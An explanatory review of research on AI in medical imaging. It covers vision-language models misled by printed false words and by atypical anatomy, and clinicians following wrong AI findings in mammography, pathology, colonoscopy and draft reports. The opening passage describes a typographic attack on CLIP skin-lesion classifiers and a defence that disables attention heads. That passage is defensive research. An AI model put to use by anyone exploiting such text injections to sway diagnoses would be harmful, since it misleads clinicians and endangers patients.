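*T*(*h*) = Σₓ [ Σₜ *w*ₜ *A*ₜ(*h*, *x*) / Σₜ *A*ₜ(*h*, *x*) ].

Here *A*ₜ(*h*, *x*) is the attention that head *h* puts on patch *t* of photograph *x*, and *w*ₜ is 1 if the patch contains writing and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a head puts 0.1 of its attention on patches with writing, 0.3 on other patches and 0.6 on the summary token itself. The score excludes the summary token, so this photograph adds 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25, to the head's score.

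A few heads had very high scores, and the information about words rose sharply only after the layers containing these heads. The researchers switched off one head at a time, starting with the highest score, by setting its contribution to the summary token to zero. They left a head off only if this improved accuracy on photographs with false words. They stopped once accuracy on ordinary photographs had fallen by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row without improvement.

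This left between 8 and 29 heads switched off, at most about a tenth of the total. Accuracy on the photographs with false words rose by 17 to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on the same kind of photographs without writing fell by less than one point. In a further test, the researchers kept these heads on but varied how much attention the heads gave to the image patches. The less attention the patches received, the less the false word affected the answer. This is good evidence that the heads carry the word's influence and don't merely respond to writing.

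The researchers applied the method to WhyLesionCLIP, the skin-lesion model that lost accuracy when they added misleading text. The table shows its accuracy on four sets of photographs.

| Photographs | No added words | False words | False words, heads switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 (benign or malignant) | 77.8% | 55.2% | 70.9% |
| Melanoma | 84.1% | 62.1% | 81.4% |
| BCN20k (8 diagnoses) | 32.0% | 19.7% | 26.5% |
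| HAM10k (7 diagnoses) | 35.7% | 19.5% | 24.4% |

On the melanoma photographs, switching off the heads recovered 19.3 of the 22 percentage points lost to the false words, so the encoder must still have contained the visual evidence that the words had outweighed. The recovery was only partial on the harder sets. The ISIC2019 result is also a less independent test, because the researchers used that set to choose the heads.

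Training may also play a part. Probes detected printed words more easily in a sister model for X-rays than in the skin model, and the researchers suggest this may be because the X-ray model's training images contained "R" markers.

The method is seriously limited as a defence because it blocks only the route from the writing to the summary token. Many generative models also pass the tokens for individual patches to the language model, so the writing could still affect the answer. The researchers have shown the effect only in CLIP classifiers. The altered models also became much worse at reading words, losing 8 to 30 percentage points on a reading test, so they would be a poor choice where a side marker matters. On ordinary photographs, detecting and blurring the writing protected better than switching off heads.

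### Expectation against visible anatomy

What a model learned in training can lead it to misread an image even when nobody adds false text. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) paired 100 medical images of rare anatomy with 100 of typical anatomy. The rare cases included extra fingers, fused kidneys, and organs in a mirror image of the usual layout. The models had to answer simple questions, such as how many fingers a hand has or which side the tip of the heart is on.

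Across 25 models, average accuracy was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on rare anatomy. The last column of the table shows how often the models gave an answer for a rare image that would have been correct for typical anatomy.

| | Typical anatomy | Rare anatomy | "Typical" answer on rare anatomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
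| MedGemma 4B | 69.9% | 33.0% | 44.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% |

The models answered "five" for 74% of hands or feet with extra digits and "two" for 96% of fused kidneys. The images can't have been very hard to read, because three students with little experience in radiology could read them.

Model size made little difference on the rare cases. The smallest Qwen3-VL model scored 25.0% on them, and one with more than 100 times as many parameters scored 25.9%. More reasoning time changed the results for three leading models by only 1 to 4 percentage points. A warning that the image might show rare anatomy raised the scores of seven of eight models by 4 to 14 points but lowered the eighth's. When the researchers allowed "unsure" as an answer, leading models chose it for only 2.5% of the rare images.

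The researchers then reversed the expectation. They told three models that the anatomy was probably atypical, suggested a specific atypical answer, and asked them to give a different answer only if the image clearly supported it. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 44% to 95% on rare anatomy and fell from 80% to 42% on typical anatomy.

The rise is weak evidence about GPT-5's ability to read the images, because the suggested answer was correct for the rare ones. The fall is stronger evidence, because GPT-5 gave wrong answers about ordinary anatomy that it had mostly judged correctly before, even though the instruction allowed it to rely on the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results were similar, but Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on typical anatomy fell only from 67% to 57%.

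Expectation may be only part of the explanation. In two open models, the image encoder often gave similar representations to typical and rare images of the same body part, so the difference may already be faint when it reaches the language model. However, the researchers averaged over whole images, which can hide a small detail such as an extra finger. When they asked two models to draw a box around each structure instead of giving a number, most of the errors on rare anatomy remained.

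Which expectation dominates can also depend on the question. For 70 of the images, the researchers asked for a clinical decision, such as whether to offer a routine scan or refer a pregnant patient for genetic counselling. GPT-5 was now right in 88.6% of rare cases and only 22.9% of typical ones. It usually chose the more cautious option, which was correct for rare anatomy and wrong for typical anatomy. Its overall accuracy was about 56%, compared with the 50% it would have scored by always choosing the cautious option.

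## How often do clinicians follow a wrong AI finding?

To measure how often clinicians follow wrong AI findings, researchers have given radiologists and pathologists cases with known answers, along with AI output that was sometimes wrong. The error rates they report range from 7% to about 80%, largely because the studies counted different things. None of the main experiments used a vision-language model. Their AI was simulated or built for a single task, and it gave a category, a mark or a number rather than written advice.

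### Wrong categories beside a mammogram

Later work most often starts from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from 1 (nothing abnormal) to 5 (very probably cancer) and guides the patient's next steps. Each mammogram was shown with a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

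| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists, who had more than 15 years of practice on average, rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow AI ratings that were too high, which would lead to unnecessary tests for healthy women.

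The gap of 60 percentage points in the first row probably combines the harm done by wrong suggestions with the benefit of right ones. The published comparison can't separate the two because it has no group that rated the mammograms without suggestions. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% correctly by themselves (an invented figure), the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and the right ones raised it by 20. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of this research, adds that the suggestions' error rate of 12 in 40 was far above that of systems in clinical use, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but doesn't show how large the effect would be in routine screening.

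AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a newer experiment from Milan that did include unaided readings. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms several times, at least a month apart. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists. When the recommendation came first, the radiologists followed the wrong category in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they gave their own rating first, they changed a correct rating to match the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%). The researchers call the second effect anchoring, but it is also a commission error in the strict sense.

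The 33.9% figure probably underestimates how often the radiologists abandoned a correct rating, because the 180 cases apparently include some they had rated wrongly from the start. If 85% of their first ratings were correct, for example, they would have abandoned about 40% of those. The least experienced radiologists followed the wrong category most often (41.7% when it came first, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced), though each group had only two radiologists.

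Physicians follow wrong advice from people too. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount whichever source was named. The problem may therefore have less to do with trust in machines than with how people use advice when they are unsure.

### Missed cancers and false alarms

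Software can also mislead by marking nothing. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with Lunit, a commercial program that outlines suspicious areas and scores each one up to 100. It displayed every area that scored at least 10.

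The researchers chose the cases so that the program was often wrong. It marked 26 cancers correctly and missed 14. It also put a false mark on the images of 14 of the 20 women without cancer.

On the 14 cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI (ten cancers) and 39% with it (five or six). These omission errors are the more troubling kind in screening, because a woman whose cancer goes unnoticed is sent home.

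False alarms had the opposite effect, making readers less likely to recall a healthy woman. On the 14 healthy women with a false mark, median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such mammogram, on which the program had marked three areas. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when they read it without AI, and two did with it.

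One possible reason is that the program gave those three areas low scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The score of 10 may have reassured a reader who was already worried about that area. A false mark is also easy to check because it shows the reader where to look, whereas finding a cancer the program missed would require searching the whole image again.

The results have another possible explanation, because every reader worked without AI first. Any other change between the rounds would look like an effect of the program. The medians imply that a typical reader recalled about 21 women in the first round and about 14 in the second, out of the 28 whose cases the program got wrong. If readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone, they would have found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms, which matches the results. Having half of the readers start with the program would have separated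 the two explanations.

The eye-tracking data count somewhat against a general change of this kind. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as finding that the readers' gaze changed only when the program was wrong. On the cancers the program missed, their eyes came to rest 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without. That is about one fewer pause with AI in the roughly half-minute they took to read a case. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain the whole drop in sensitivity. The readers may also have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the program had marked nothing there.

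The program's output was wrong in 28 of 60 cases, much more often than a hospital would accept. It isn't clear how this affected the results. Readers may learn to distrust a program that is often wrong, and they get little practice in catching mistakes when it is nearly always right. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to a good system might overlook a decline in its performance after a software update. The readers in this study had little experience with AI, and the study tested only one company's product.

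Experience seems to strongly affect how readers respond to false marks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI wrongly marked some harmless variations in the arteries. The table shows how often readers rated the scans with these false marks as unremarkable.

| Readers | Without AI | With a false mark |
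|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 readings | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The very experienced readers' total did not change, which fits the finding that experienced mammogram readers could dismiss false marks. But very experienced radiologists did follow wrong BI-RADS categories. Someone who knows what a normal artery looks like can check a mark on one, whereas a category sums up the whole image, so checking it means making the assessment again. Neighbouring categories can also be hard to tell apart.

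### Estimates that move towards the AI's number

When the answer is a number, a clinician can also move only partway toward the AI's answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure before some genetic tests, because a test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts first estimated alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with a real AI model's estimate on the screen. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

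Researchers describe how far a person moves towards a suggestion by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

If a pathologist first estimates 30%, the AI gives 60% and the pathologist settles on 45%, the weight is (45 − 30)/(60 − 30) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the AI, and 1 means the pathologist adopted its estimate. The weight is negative if the pathologist moves away from the AI's estimate, and undefined if the AI's estimate equals the pathologist's first estimate.

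A weight of 0.5 isn't necessarily a sign of bias. If the two estimates have independent errors and neither is too high or too low on average, the most accurate combination gives the AI a weight of

(variance of the person's errors) / (variance of the person's errors + variance of the AI's errors).

The best weight to give the AI is 0.5 when it and the person are equally accurate, and 0.8 when its typical error is half the size of the person's. Anchoring becomes harmful when people give the AI the same weight on images it has misjudged as on the others, because they usually can't tell which images it has misjudged.

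Even a moderate weight on the AI's estimate can overturn a correct decision if the AI is far off. Suppose the true share of tumour cells is 20%, the pathologist first estimates 20% and the AI gives 40%. If the pathologist gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5, the final estimate is 30%. Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25%, the minimum for one method of DNA sequencing, so this pathologist would wrongly approve the sample for the test. If the test then finds no mutation, doctors may choose the wrong treatment. If the AI had given 28%, the final estimate would have been 24% and the pathologist would have correctly rejected the sample.

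The average weight in the experiment was 0.51. Rosbach and colleagues calculated it with a variant of the formula that uses only the sizes of the differences:

|final − first| / (|final − AI's| + |final − first|).

The variant keeps every result between 0 and 1, but it also counts movement away from the AI as reliance. A pathologist who lowers an estimate from 30% to 20% when the AI gives 60% has an ordinary weight of −0.33 and a variant weight of 0.2. The researchers therefore also fitted a statistical model that predicted the final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate. The fitted weights were 0.55 for the expert's first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's.

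Both figures may still overstate the AI's influence, because experts who reread an image without AI would also change their estimates somewhat. On average, their new estimates would tend towards the truth, and therefore towards an accurate AI's estimate. A second unaided round would have shown how much of the movement was due to the AI. But the experts moved towards the AI even on images where its estimate was worse than theirs, though less strongly, so some anchoring probably occurred.

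The researchers counted a commission error when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of the 25% threshold but the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or 7%. In another 29, the expert's first estimate was on the wrong side, but the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate were both on the correct side. The AI therefore seems to have caused more wrong decisions than it corrected, even though it reduced the average error, which fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when experts had no time limit. Here too, some of the changes in both directions may have been ordinary variation between two looks at the same image.

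For half of the images the experts had only ten seconds. Commission errors were equally frequent with and without the time limit (19 in 280 estimates each), but the estimates involved missed the true value by an average of 27.8 points with the limit, compared with 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each group and widely scattered errors, that difference could easily be due to chance. The change in reliance is better supported, with the average weight rising from 0.48 without the time limit to 0.54 with it. A countdown is also a rather artificial kind of pressure, since pathologists are usually short of time because they have too many cases.

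More experienced experts relied less on the AI. The weight they gave it fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, or a total of 0.18 between those with less than five years and those with more than 15. Only two participants had less than five years' experience. The experts felt surer of their estimates with the AI than without it, and they tended to have relied on it more in the estimates they felt surest of.

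### What the percentages measure

The pathologists' 7% and the 32-percentage-point fall in the mammogram readers' sensitivity have different denominators, so comparing them doesn't show that the pathologists were much harder to mislead.

| Experiment | What the researchers counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Incorrect ratings, whatever the reader would have chosen alone | Ratings with a wrong suggestion | 55% to 80%, depending on experience |
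| Milan mammograms, AI shown second | Correct ratings changed to match the AI | Cases with a wrong recommendation | 34% |
| Taib and colleagues | Fall in the share of cancers found | Cancers that the AI missed | 32 percentage points |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Correct estimates replaced by wrong ones that agreed with the AI | All assisted estimates | 7% |

The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those for which the AI was right and a commission error was impossible. The mammogram study's result would have been similar with the same kind of denominator. The typical reader found four or five fewer of the missed cancers with the program, which is about 7.5% of the 60 mammograms.

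The calculation also works in reverse. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for five of the 20 tissue images, 140 estimates in all, and the experts were initially right in 100 of those estimates (the five and the 100 are invented). They would then have abandoned 38% of the correct estimates that the AI contradicted, which is close to the Milan result.

The figures also measure different kinds of error. The 7% covers only people who were right but changed their minds after seeing a wrong number. The 32 points are a net change, so a cancer that a reader found only in the second round would offset one found only in the first. They also concern omissions, where there was no wrong finding to accept. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors, uses a looser definition. It counts any answer that matches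 the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, which would include mistakes that the trainee would have made anyway.

The share of all cases in which clinicians follow a wrong AI finding indicates how many patients are likely to be affected, but it applies to a hospital only if its AI is wrong as often as the AI in the experiment. The share of AI errors that clinicians follow indicates how much protection their review provides, and a hospital can multiply it by its own system's error rate to estimate the share of its cases that would be affected.

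### Why results can improve overall

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and two radiologists read only those that scored 10, while one radiologist read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

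Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, and the radiologists had 44% less reading to do. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results, which cover interval cancers, those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round. If radiologists had been too relaxed about mammograms with low scores, interval cancers should have become more common.

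Interval cancers were no more common in the AI group, with 1.55 per 1,000 women (82 cases) compared with 1.76 (93 cases) in the other group. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so. It did not establish a decrease, since a difference of this size could easily have arisen by chance.

Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, while specificity was 98.5% in both. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, or 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) for the AI group. It was higher with AI mostly because screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, and interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers might have caused trouble years later, but others might never have done so, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Sánchez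 notes that the trial did not measure how often this happened, or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI doesn't contradict the experiments in which wrong AI output misled radiologists. The effect on overall sensitivity depends on how many cancers the AI misses:

change in sensitivity = (1 − *m*) × *g* − *m* × *l*.

Here *m* is the share of cancers that the AI misses, *g* is the gain in sensitivity on those it marks, and *l* is the loss on those it misses. Suppose 100 women have cancer and the AI marks 90 of them. Without AI, radiologists find 67 of those 90 and seven of the other ten. With AI, they find 75 of the 90 but only four of the ten, a loss similar to the one in the eye-tracking study. The total rises from 74 to 79, but three women whose cancers the radiologists would have found without AI get a normal result. A trial that reports only totals would show the gain of five but not those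 three misses.

If readers' sensitivity falls by 32 points on the cancers an AI misses, an AI that misses 10% of cancers does more good than harm only if it raises sensitivity on the others by more than 3.6 points. In the eye-tracking study, the program missed 14 of 40 cancers, so the gain would have to exceed 17 points. The high share of errors in that test set was useful for studying readers' reactions, but it makes the set a poor guide to the program's overall value.

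The share of cancers an AI misses in real screening depends on which cancers one counts. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in data from Norway's screening programme, the newer version of one commercial model gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers. Help with interval cancers would be most valuable because radiologists had already missed them or they were not yet visible.

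MASAI also tested an entire screening workflow. When a cancer received a low score, the radiologist saw no warning and there was no second radiologist to catch a mistake. The interval cancer results suggest that such cases did not outweigh the benefits, but the published results don't include how many there were.

Smaller studies have also found benefits. RSNA (2025) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists were more accurate with AI and spent more of their attention on suspicious areas. Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes* adds that average sensitivity and specificity did not clearly differ with and without AI, so the gain in accuracy was probably in how well the radiologists ranked the cases by suspicion.

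Older software gives some reason for caution. American hospitals widely adopted computer-aided detection, which put marks on mammograms. Studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to show the expected benefit, as Pesapane recalls in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* Pesapane, who led the Milan experiment, puts part of the blame on how radiologists read alongside the software. Sánchez points out that large trials have tested the benefits, while the evidence on harms comes from small or weakly designed studies. Trials are also seldom large enough to detect harm, so a lack of strong evidence for harm is not evidence of safety.

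### Skill after the AI is switched off

Regular use of AI might also make clinicians worse when they work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible adenomas on the video. Across 44 randomised trials, the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, was 44.7% with such software and 36.7% without it (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

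Zhou's article reviews a study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues from four Polish centres that introduced the software in late 2021. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies performed without AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Romańczyk found the result surprising and suspected over-reliance on AI was part of the cause. HMP Global Learning Network quotes the study's more cautious published conclusion, that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection.

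Zhou's main objection is that the patients before and after may have differed. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and it is unclear how they selected patients in the second period. They also didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. If the doctors were busier in the second period, they could have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill.

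The share of women dropped from 62% to 55%, which should have raised the detection rate slightly rather than lowered it, because men are more likely to have adenomas. After the researchers adjusted for sex and age, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the second period. The fall seems to have been in less dangerous growths. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, and the doctors found cancer in six patients in the first period and eight in the second.

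A longer study from Japan found no such decline in detection without AI after the software was introduced. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. According to an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, while the others stayed about the same. The editorial also notes that the study included no beginners, for whom loss of skill may matter most, and that developers of the software were among the researchers.

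*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in the same journal, points out that in the Japanese data, doctors found more large adenomas, and invasive cancer at more than twice the rate, in the examinations without AI. It suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths while they overlook dangerous ones.

That explanation is possible, but invasive cancers are usually harder to overlook than small adenomas, so a twofold difference may well mean that the patients examined without AI were already more likely to have cancer. Matching can't remove differences that the researchers did not record. By contrast, in the 22 randomised trials that reported advanced growths, Zhou notes, doctors found them in more patients with AI (12.7%) than without it (11.5%).

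If the Polish result is right, trials that compare doctors' examinations with and without AI could overstate its benefit, because doctors who have become worse at working alone would make the AI look better. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. Zhou replies that one would first need to know whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had already been using AI.

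## Are errors in fluent AI text harder to catch, and what helps clinicians catch them?

A vision-language model usually responds in sentences and often gives reasons for its conclusion, unlike the AI in the reader studies on mammograms and tissue images. Those reasons could make a wrong answer easier to catch, because a clinician can compare each one with the image, or they could make the wrong answer more convincing. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. Several trials of written advice provide partial, indirect evidence.

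### Wrong advice about written cases

For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using the usual reference sources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

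Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. Participants averaged 84.9% with the error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, and the adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the error-free recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three of the recommendations contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the gap on those with flawed recommendations was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

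Like the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the trial had no group without AI, so the gap doesn't isolate the harm. It also had no group of untrained physicians. The course evidently didn't give full protection, but it may have given some.

Experience protected readers better in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an October 2026 simulation with 20 radiology residents. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote 15 fictional breast-imaging cases, which two radiologists checked and corrected. Each case included a written description of the findings and an AI estimate of cancer risk with a short interpretation. The cases had two versions, one with an estimate that fitted the case and one with an estimate that was off by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of each case.

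The ten residents in the earlier years of training chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when the estimate fitted and 45.3% when it didn't. For cancers, their correct choices fell from 23 out of 25 to 12 out of 25. The ten advanced residents, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation, scored 90.7% and 89.3%, respectively.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the less experienced residents' median confidence in the AI was 4 when its estimates were right and 3 when they were wrong. For the advanced residents, the figures were 5 and 1. The less experienced residents seem to have had some doubts about the wrong estimates, but not enough to overrule the AI.

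In both experiments, all the findings were in the text, so physicians could check each statement in the advice against the case description without looking at an image. When a model describes a scan, the finding itself may be wrong (for example, "no enlarged lymph nodes"), and the clinician has to search the image to check it. The effects may therefore not be the same size with images. Physicians would probably still adopt some of the AI's errors, because those in the experiments did so even though they knew that AI makes mistakes and were free to ignore it.

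### Do reasons make a wrong answer more convincing?

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test with images, a randomised experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI, and the other three received GPT-4's advice in different formats, with any mistakes left in.

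| Format of the advice | Average length | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a brief reason | 209 words | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

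In the last column, the lower figure in each range is for wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation, and the higher figure is for wrong diagnoses with an incorrect explanation. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.

The step-by-step advice was three times as long as the short answer, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with either one, so detail alone did not make errors more persuasive. The list of five diagnoses did much worse. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that because the list looks complete, readers stop considering other diagnoses.

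But the model was wrong in only four of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, five with short answers and seven with lists. If the cases where the lists were wrong were also harder, radiologists would have made more of the same mistakes even without advice. Some of the gain from step-by-step reasoning may also have come from its advice being correct more often. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It disappeared when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, although that analysis also left out the cases where the format had made the most difference.

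How good the reasons seem may matter more than how long they are. Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital had ten readers evaluate 100 chest cases with X-ray, CT, MRI or PET images, as described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. In one setup, GPT-5 received radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right in 76% of cases. In the other, GPT-4o received the images themselves and was right in 27%. (AuntMinnie credits the descriptions with the improvement, but the models were different too.)

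When the model's rationale was higher quality, readers were less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept an incorrect one (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, a woman with a lump in her chest wall had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer, and described the CT findings in a rationale that scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of five readers accepted the suggestion.

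The balance depends heavily on the model's accuracy. Suppose readers reject 30% of correct suggestions and accept 30% of incorrect ones (both figures are invented). Based on the odds ratios, better rationales would lower the first rate to 25% and raise the second to 42%. If the model is right 76% of the time, readers would accept about four more correct suggestions and three more incorrect ones per 100 suggestions. If it is right 27% of the time, they would accept about one more correct suggestion and nine more incorrect ones.

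The researchers did not randomize the quality of the rationales, so a wrong diagnosis with a good rationale may simply have been more plausible, and therefore tempting to readers however the model presented it. Expertise helped here too, as more expert readers had about half the odds of accepting an incorrect suggestion (odds ratio 0.54).

References to the literature have a similar effect. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built CORA, a program that answers questions by searching dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and shows the passages it used. 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they recorded their own answer, saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own.

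Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Based on the published counts, CORA was right in all 110 corrected cases. In the 44 cases where the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, no physician found the right answer. Little of the gain therefore came from physicians simply reconsidering their answers.

In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they judged that none of the sources supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they judged that at least one did. No source could have proved a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that some passages covered the right disease or drug but lacked the fact needed to settle the question.

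The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have read the sources more favourably. The questions also contained no images, but a vision-language model's description of a scan could play the same role as the sources. This is because the description looks like evidence that someone has already checked, even when both it and the verdict are wrong, as in the experiment on surgical video.

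### Draft reports

A radiologist who edits a draft has less to write, but may also miss something because the draft omits it. Two studies have measured the effects of starting from a draft. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), one radiologist and two residents reported 20 chest CT scans. Each reader started from a standard template for a normal scan for half of the scans, and from a simulated AI draft for the other half. The researchers used GPT-4 to build the drafts from the original reports and to insert one to three errors in half of them.

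Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the draft. An independent radiologist found about eight clinically significant errors in 30 reports written with drafts (0.27 per report) and about 11 in 29 reports written without them (0.38 per report).

That is far too few to show that drafts are safe. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 fewer errors per report with drafts to 0.23 more, so the data are compatible with errors rising by more than half. Only about 15 of the assisted reports began with planted errors, and the researchers did not report how many of those errors survived. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, correct or not, which would draw attention to an invented nodule but not to a real one the draft left out. Four of the seven authors work for a company that develops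 radiology AI.

The second study is much larger and comes from routine care. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied a drafting model introduced at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals around Chicago. The model drafted a report within seconds of the X-ray, and radiologists could load and edit the draft in their usual software. The researchers compared 11,980 X-rays reported using drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they began using the model.

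The average time per report fell by 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds. Colleagues who did not use the drafts showed no change in speed, so a general speed-up in the department is unlikely to explain the drop. The radiologists also edited the drafts, with median edits equivalent to 31% of the draft's words for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays, although editing the wording doesn't prove that they checked the images carefully.

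Radiologists reviewed the quality of 800 of the reports without knowing which half their colleagues had written with drafts. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy between the two groups. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 reports written with drafts and 16 written without.

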